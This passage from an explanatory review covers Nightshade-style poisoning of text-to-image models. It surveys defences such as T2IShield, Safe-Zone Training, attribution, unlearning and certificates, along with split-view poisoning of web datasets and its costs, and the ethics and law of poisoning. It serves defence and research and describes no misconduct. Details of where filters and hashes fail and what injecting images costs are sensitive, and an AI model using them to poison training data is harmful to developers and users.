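A poisoned "dog" probably wouldn't set off either detector, though no one seems to have run T2IShield on a Nightshade model. The model draws a cat in the snow when someone asks for a dog in the snow, so "snow" still has its own region and the maps still differ. T2IShield might detect implosion, since Ding and colleagues found that the maps for "dog" and "hat" looked alike in an imploded model, but by then the problem would already be visible in the pictures.

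T2IShield then searches for the trigger. It splits a suspicious prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, keeps the half whose picture still resembles the original one, and repeats. This works if one word determines the whole picture. But in "a dog running in snow", the search could settle on "dog" even in a clean model, because the main subject has the most influence on the picture.

*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two other defences with similar limits. One changes characters or words in the prompt so that the trigger no longer works. Replacing "dog" with "puppy" doesn't help against Nightshade, because the poisoning also affects related words. The other, UFID, generates variations of a picture and measures how similar they are. This works against a backdoor that keeps producing the same picture, but a model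 poisoned to draw cats for "dog" can probably make its cats as varied as a clean model's dogs.

### Safe-Zone Training

Trainers could also change the training procedure so that poisoned images do less harm. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Safe-Zone Training for textual inversion, the form of fine-tuning that learns only a new word vector. The poison here is a perturbation added to a handful of pictures to stop the new word from capturing what they show.

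The first of the method's three parts is JPEG compression. Perturbations consist largely of fine detail, which compression discards. Compression also makes the calculated pattern more like random error.

The second part is to train only at the noisier steps. A diffusion model learns from latents with different amounts of added noise:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here z₀ is the clean latent, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 to 0 as the step t rises. Near t = 0 there is almost no noise to detect, so the network's best prediction is close to zero whatever the prompt. At the highest steps, the latent is almost pure noise, and the network can return its input. Training therefore shapes the new word mainly at the low and middle steps. Attacks that use the same training loss put most of their perturbation there too, and training at the noisier steps avoids much of it.

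The third part is a mask. Software outlines the object in each picture, and the training loss counts only errors inside the outline or in a small margin around it. Without a mask, the perturbation makes the model associate the new word with the background as much as with the object. The mask blocks the background's influence, but the perturbation on the object remains.

Styborski and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six kinds of poison. The scores below measure how closely the generated images resemble clean versions of the training pictures, not how often the attacks succeed. They come from an image-recognition network called DINOv2, and higher is better.

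| Training method | Average over six poisons | Encoder attack only |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| JPEG compression | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Noisier steps | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Loss mask | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| JPEG compression and noisier steps | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| JPEG compression and loss mask | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Ordinary training on clean pictures also scored 0.46, so by this measure the full method made up for all the damage. Most of the gain came from compression and the mask. Using only the noisier steps hardly helped by itself and gave worse results on three of the six poisons, but it did help when added to compression without the mask.

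The encoder attack is the closest of the six to Nightshade, because it moves a picture's latent towards that of an unrelated picture. Safe-Zone Training worked well against it, but all six attacks poison fine-tuning data, and the experiments did not include a base model trained on a large dataset with some poison mixed in.

Two of the three parts would be hard to use on a base model. A base model must also learn from the less noisy steps to draw fine detail properly. A mask around the dog would keep the region where Nightshade's changes matter most, and the trainer would need a mask for every image. Compression takes little enough computation to use on a web scrape, but the generator would learn from lower-quality pictures.

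*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* presents a robust image encoder that targets the attack's mechanism more directly, and tests it with Nightshade samples.

### Training the poison away

Continued training on clean data might eventually repair a poisoned model, even without a special defense. Shan and colleagues tested this by poisoning a copy of Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 Nightshade samples, then training it further on random clean pairs from LAION-5B. The attack weakened as the clean data increased, but after 200,000 pairs it still succeeded 84% of the time.

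Concept sparsity helps explain why the repair was so slow. If "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions, only about 200 of 200,000 random pairs contain the word. The rest mostly teach the model about other things.

A trainer who knew that "dog" was broken could probably fix it much faster by collecting thousands of dog pictures. The experiment with random data is closer to what happens when nobody has noticed the problem. It also used 500 poison samples, five times the headline figure of 100, and the effect of a smaller attack might fade sooner.

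Ding and colleagues studied repair after implosion, using clean-label poison. They first considered two filters that might have prevented the implosion. A CLIP alignment filter strict enough to remove half the poison would also remove 21% of the clean data. For the second, filtering by training loss, they found that clean and poisoned pairs fitted in with the rest of the dataset almost equally well.

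They then took an imploded copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained it on clean data.

| Clean pairs added | Images that matched their prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6% |
| 5,000 | 66.0% |
| 10,000 | 70.2% |
| 20,000 | 71.5% |
| 30,000 | 73.3% |
| Model before poisoning | 90% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 10,000 pairs, and all 30,000 closed only half the gap. The update that caused the implosion had used 50,000 pairs, 20,000 of them poisoned. Ding and colleagues argue that a model with tangled associations has more to relearn than a clean model has to learn when it is poisoned. They conclude that returning to the last clean version is probably more efficient.

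Their experiment doesn't show how quickly a single broken concept recovers, but Shan and colleagues' result suggests that routine updates would repair it slowly too.

### Returning to an earlier version

To roll back a poisoned model, the trainer needs a copy saved before the attack and records of the data used in each update to identify that copy. If poisoned images arrived gradually over several updates, the last clean version could be quite old.

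The trainer would then lose everything the model had learned since, or have to repeat the later updates. Repeating them with the same data would bring the poison back unless the trainer found and removed it first.

A model trained from scratch on a poisoned scrape may have no clean version. Copies saved partway through training could also contain some of the damage. If the developer has already released the weights, people who downloaded the poisoned model will still have it, along with any fine-tuned versions they made.

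### Noticing one broken concept

None of this helps if the developer never notices the attack. Average quality scores hardly change when one concept breaks, so the developer has to test concepts individually.

This needn't take much compute. Suppose a developer generates ten images for each of 2,000 concepts and flags any concept that a classifier fails to recognise in at least six of them. If the classifier fails on 85% of images for a poisoned concept and 8% for a clean one, this test has about a 99% chance of catching the poisoned concept. It would produce only about 0.08 false alarms on average across all 2,000 concepts.

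The test needs 20,000 images. Wang and colleagues measured about 14 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, one card would finish in just over three days. Larger models take longer, but a company could split the work across many processors.

In practice, false alarms would be much more common, because clean models draw some things badly, especially rare ones. A better test would compare each concept's score with its score in the previous version of the model, using the same prompts and random seeds. A sudden drop for "dog" and "puppy" together would be much stronger evidence of poisoning than a low score for one obscure word.

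Choosing which concepts to test is harder, because an attacker can pick any concept and a list of 2,000 common nouns leaves out most artists, products and fictional characters. Bleed-through to a related word on the list might still reveal the attack. The test also checks only whether the right concept is present, so it would miss an attack that made every CEO bald.

### Tracing the damage to its source

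Once a tester finds that "dog" produces cats, the next step is to find the images responsible. Data attribution methods try to identify the training images that most influenced a given output, but they used to take too much computation for routine use. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) trained a fast search system to imitate a slower attribution method. The system finds influential images in a few seconds, even for Stable Diffusion models trained on LAION.

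*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method that compares small patches of the generated picture with patches of the training images, without using the model. This could easily mislead someone investigating Nightshade. The output shows a cat, while the poisoned images look like dogs, so the closest patches would probably come from unpoisoned cat photos. A method that accounts for how the model learned from each image should have a better chance of finding the poisoned ones.

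*What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents ConceptLens, a tool that uses a vision-language model to check whether an image expresses the concepts in its text. Chang and colleagues report that it detects basic data poisoning well, but they also found that images containing advertisements can be harmful while still matching their text. Nightshade samples might pose a similar difficulty because their captions are correct. The paper describes ConceptLens as a detection tool and not a defence in itself.

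*Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model's output, to find poisoned examples so that the trainer can remove their effect. The attacks it covers, including the clean-label attack Witches' Brew, target image classifiers. No published attribution study seems to have traced concept-level poison in an image generator.

### Removing what the model learned

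Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) lists three ways to do this: retraining without the data, continuing to train on the remaining data, and adjusting the weights to approximate retraining.

Retraining is normally the standard by which researchers judge the other two. With poison, it works only if the trainer has found enough of the bad data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) expresses this as a ratio:

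γ = |D_forget| / |D_m|

D_m is all the manipulated data, D_forget is the part the trainer has identified, and γ is the fraction of D_m that is in D_forget. Unlearning gets harder as γ falls, because the data the trainer keeps still contain the rest of the poison. The loss filter that Shan and colleagues tested on Nightshade gives a γ of 0.47, and repeating the update without the samples it caught would still corrupt SDXL.

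*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an unlearning method for this situation and tests it on image classifiers with 0.2% to 2% of the data poisoned. In these tests, the trainer knew of anywhere from one poisoned sample to all of them. *MUBox* (2025) assumes that the trainer has already found the poison. Even then, in its tests on a small classifier, how well unlearning worked depended heavily on the type of attack. One method maintained the classifier's accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000.

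Most unlearning research on image generators aims to stop a model from drawing something, rather than to repair a poisoned prompt. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) defines success as a model that no longer generates a given concept, such as a celebrity or an artistic style. If poisoning has made "dog" produce cats, the trainer needs to break that link and restore the link between "dog" and dogs. Removing "dog" would complete the damage the attacker intended, and removing "cat" would break that prompt too without repairing "dog".

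T2IShield comes closer because its final step edits what a single word does. After locating a trigger, it changes the model so that the trigger has the same effect as an empty prompt. With an editing method called Refact, this reduced the backdoors' success rate from 97% to 1% and raised the similarity between the repaired model's pictures and normal ones from 0.52 to 0.85, where 1 means identical. A second method, UCE, reduced the success rate to 20% but barely changed the similarity, at 0.53.

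Giving a word an empty meaning is fine for a nonsense trigger but not for "dog", since a prompt for a dog in the snow might then produce only snow. The trainer could instead try to make "dog" behave like an unpoisoned word with a similar meaning. That is difficult because bleed-through has probably damaged "puppy" and "husky" as well.

Unlearning may not last, either. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack that reverses the unlearning done by several leading methods based on fine-tuning, and a new method that resists the attack better. So even when a word looks repaired, the weights may still hold traces of the old association, and the developer should test the word again after later updates.

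### Guarantees against poisoning

The evidence for all these defences comes from experiments, and a new attack might get around them. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that altering up to a set number of training examples can't change a model's output beyond a stated limit. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes how to calculate such guarantees for models trained with standard gradient methods, even if the attacker can change both the data and the labels.

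*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the idea to text. One of its certificates gives the minimum number of training examples an attacker would have to corrupt to change any token (a word or piece of a word) in a model's answer.

There seems to be no published certificate against concept-level poison in a diffusion model. To be useful for a small update to SDXL, a certificate would have to cover at least the 100 or so poisoned pairs that Nightshade needs. It would also need a precise definition of a correct picture. A text certificate can check whether any token has changed, but the same check on pixels wouldn't work because two good pictures of a dog can differ in every pixel.

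## Has a deployed model been poisoned this way?

The research on Nightshade doesn't document any released image generator that the tool has damaged. Shan, Ding, Wu and their colleagues poisoned all the corrupted models in their experiments themselves. The evidence is better for two earlier steps: outsiders can get images into a web-scale dataset, and many people have downloaded a tool for making poisoned ones.

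### Planting images in a dataset

Public image collections such as LAION-400M are mostly lists of web addresses and captions. Users have to download the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. Some domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one can serve different pictures at the listed addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* calls this attack split-view poisoning, because the list's compiler and the downloader see different pictures.

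At July 2023 prices, the attack would have cost $60 a year for control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Even new datasets are vulnerable, because they take so long to compile. On the day COYO-700M was released in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

The researchers also checked whether people still download from these lists. They bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests for pictures. To exclude search engines and other crawlers, they counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of a dataset's pictures on those domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests. They still counted more than 800 downloads in six months.

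The researchers' server answered every request with an error message, so nobody received a poisoned image. Wu and colleagues cite this work as a demonstration "in the wild" that attackers can insert images into training data. That slightly overstates the result, because the researchers showed that they could have inserted images but did not insert any.

The researchers measured the possible damage separately, by swapping pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M. In one test, 1,000 swapped pictures made CLIP misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time. A second test, also with 1,000 pictures, aimed to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The researchers did not train a diffusion model or corrupt a whole concept in either test.

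Corrupting a concept this way would be harder, because the attacker can't change the captions on the list. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled about 204,000 of LAION-400M's pictures. If their captions were typical, only about 100 would contain the word "dragon". The 2% rule from Nightshade's tests suggests that poisoning "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on the whole dataset would take about 8,500 samples. Both figures are rough, and an attacker who chose domains by their captions would control more than 100 "dragon" pictures.

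#### What the maintainers changed

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing a SHA-256 hash of each picture. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file gives a different string. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that sent about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes.

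Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data, because websites resize and re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one version of Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A trainer who required a match would throw away more than 60% of the pictures still available. A hash that tolerates small edits would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to pass it.

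Hashes don't catch an image that was poisoned before it was added to the list. If an artist posts a Nightshade image and a new scrape collects it, a matching hash only shows that later users received the same poisoned file.

The researchers searched for signs of an earlier split-view attack, such as a domain that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. The LAION-400M search was less thorough, because about 183 million of the pictures had changed by August 2022 and they examined only a few thousand domains. It also ended before Nightshade's release and wouldn't have found artists who post treated pictures on their own pages.

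### Counting downloads

Nightshade's developers released it to the public in January 2024. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days, according to Artnet News. The developers said the requests had saturated their campus network connection. They didn't track where the downloads came from.

The later download totals are second-hand. DevX's undated *University of Chicago lab protects artists* puts Nightshade at more than 1.6 million downloads. The University of Cambridge announcement about LightShed, from around June 2025, gives almost nine million for Nightshade and Glaze together. Glaze, which isn't designed to poison base models, may account for most of those. The developers' home page for Glaze, which also links to Nightshade, gives no total for either tool.

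None of these figures measures how many poisoned pictures are in any training set. One person might download the program three times and never post a picture, while another might use it on a whole portfolio. A scraper may also miss the poisoned pictures, or the trainer may filter them out.

Suppose each of 1.6 million downloads led to one posted picture, and one in a hundred of those pictures reached a particular training set. The set would contain 16,000 Nightshade images. If they all targeted "dragon", they would exceed the roughly 12,500 that the 2% rule gives for a dataset of 600 million pairs. If they were spread evenly over 2,000 concepts, there would be eight per concept, far fewer than the 50 to 100 that worked even in small updates.

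Real artists would fall somewhere between these extremes, since many people paint dragons and few paint staplers. The destination concept also matters, because the effects of dragons altered to resemble different things partly cancel out. A company could estimate all this by running a detector over the images it scraped, but outsiders can't.

### Evidence from released models

Proving that someone had poisoned a model would take more than a few strange pictures. An investigator would need to compare the model with an earlier version, and then find altered pictures of the concept it now gets wrong in the training data. Anyone who can prompt both versions can make the comparison, but the search requires the training data, which companies often keep private.

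*Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025) covers Nightshade and two earlier protective tools. The chapters on the earlier tools both have sections on real-world performance, but the Nightshade chapter does not. One of the earlier tools, Fawkes, alters photos to confuse face recognition, and its tests included services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. Testing Nightshade on a company's generator would be much harder, because the company would first have to train on poisoned images.

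The researchers who studied split-view poisoning wrote that they knew of no real attack involving a poisoned web-scale dataset. Their work predates Nightshade's release, so it can't show whether one has happened since.

The lack of a documented case is stronger evidence against poisoning for common concepts than for obscure ones. If "dog" had started to produce cats in a popular generator, many people would have noticed, but hardly anyone would notice a problem with an obscure painter's name. A company that found the damage before release would also have little reason to announce it.

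Even if many treated pictures are online, developers have several ways to avoid them:

- **Licensed data** keeps most of them out. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) reports that Google, Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images were among the companies offering users legal protection only for generators trained on pictures they had the right to use. Someone could still submit a treated picture to a stock library, but the library would know whose it was.
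- **Filtering** depends on the filter. Of the 16,000 Nightshade images in the example above, a filter based on training loss would miss about 8,500. LightShed would miss about three at its reported recall.
- **Recaptioning** removes false captions but does little against Nightshade, whose captions are true.

Some developers may avoid the problem by using old data. LAION released its lists of image addresses in 2021 and 2022, so a Nightshade image can enter the training data only if someone has since replaced the file at a listed address.

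### Is it a useful deterrent?

In statements quoted by MediaNama (2024), Nightshade's developers called opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable" and said companies can ignore them without consequences. Their stated aim is to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that paying for a licence becomes a sensible choice. In the University of Chicago podcast episode *Fighting back against AI piracy*, Ben Zhao, one of the developers, said Nightshade was meant to "give a little bit of teeth to copyright".

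A deterrent like this can work without ruining any models if companies believe that the risk is real and that avoiding it costs more than a licence. Wu and colleagues, who include several of Nightshade's developers, expect a continuing contest between attacks and defences to raise the cost of training on scraped images. That seems likely, but a cheap detector like LightShed would keep the increase far below the cost of licensing millions of pictures.

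According to The Blaze's *Data poisoning tool allows artists to corrupt AI models*, Zhao also said that malicious users would find it difficult to do real damage to large models trained on billions of samples. If so, the companies that own those models don't have much to fear from artists either, unless thousands of artists can do together what one attacker can't. That depends on enough of them targeting the same concepts.

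LightShed's developers worry that artists who rely on these tools are still at risk. The illustrator Karla Ortiz told DevX that the tools allow her to post her work online, which she needs to do to get jobs. If artists post more because they feel protected, a company that can strip out the perturbations will end up with more of their work. MediaNama reported that Nightshade's developers gave a similar warning when they released it, saying it was unlikely to stay effective for long because AI companies would find ways around it.

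Poisoning also affects people who had no part in the scraping, such as a teacher who asks for a picture of a dog for a worksheet and gets a cat. The damage could easily fall on the wrong people, because a large company can license its pictures or build a detector, while a university group training on a public list may not have the money for either. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage from a wider campaign against chatbots.

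Companies could also use the technique for their own purposes. The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI* (2023), an interview with Shan, cites two examples from the Nightshade paper. A carmaker such as Tesla could make the prompt "luxury cars" produce images of its own cars, and Disney could make prompts for its characters produce generic replacements. Shan accepted that the technique would have many uses and compared the problem with digital rights management, the software locks that protect copyrighted files. He said that people had often misused copyright protection, but that artists currently have very little power.

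Some academics defend poisoning as a form of protest. In The Conversation's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience?* (2026), researchers at Monash University argue that it can be an ethically complex response to injustice rather than simply an immoral crime. That defence is much stronger for an illustrator who poisons images of her own paintings than for a carmaker that poisons a model to get free advertising.

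### The law

It isn't clear whether using Nightshade is legal. There is no direct precedent, according to *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon*, a blog post from the software company HubSpot.

Computer-misuse laws apply to the person who causes the damage. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to carry out an unauthorised act in relation to a computer with intent to impair a program or the reliability of data, or while being reckless about whether the act will do so. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting code or information. Neither law mentions data poisoning.

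An artist who posts a treated picture on her own website never enters an AI company's computers, and the company chooses to copy the file. A prosecutor might reply that she posted it hoping to damage any model trained on it. Someone who buys an expired domain to feed false pictures to people using a dataset would probably find it harder to claim they were protecting their own work.

The EU AI Act makes companies that provide high-risk AI systems responsible for protecting them against data poisoning. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter how they behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data. Systems used to screen job applicants count as high-risk, but an ordinary image generator usually doesn't. The article doesn't make it an offence to post a poisoned picture.
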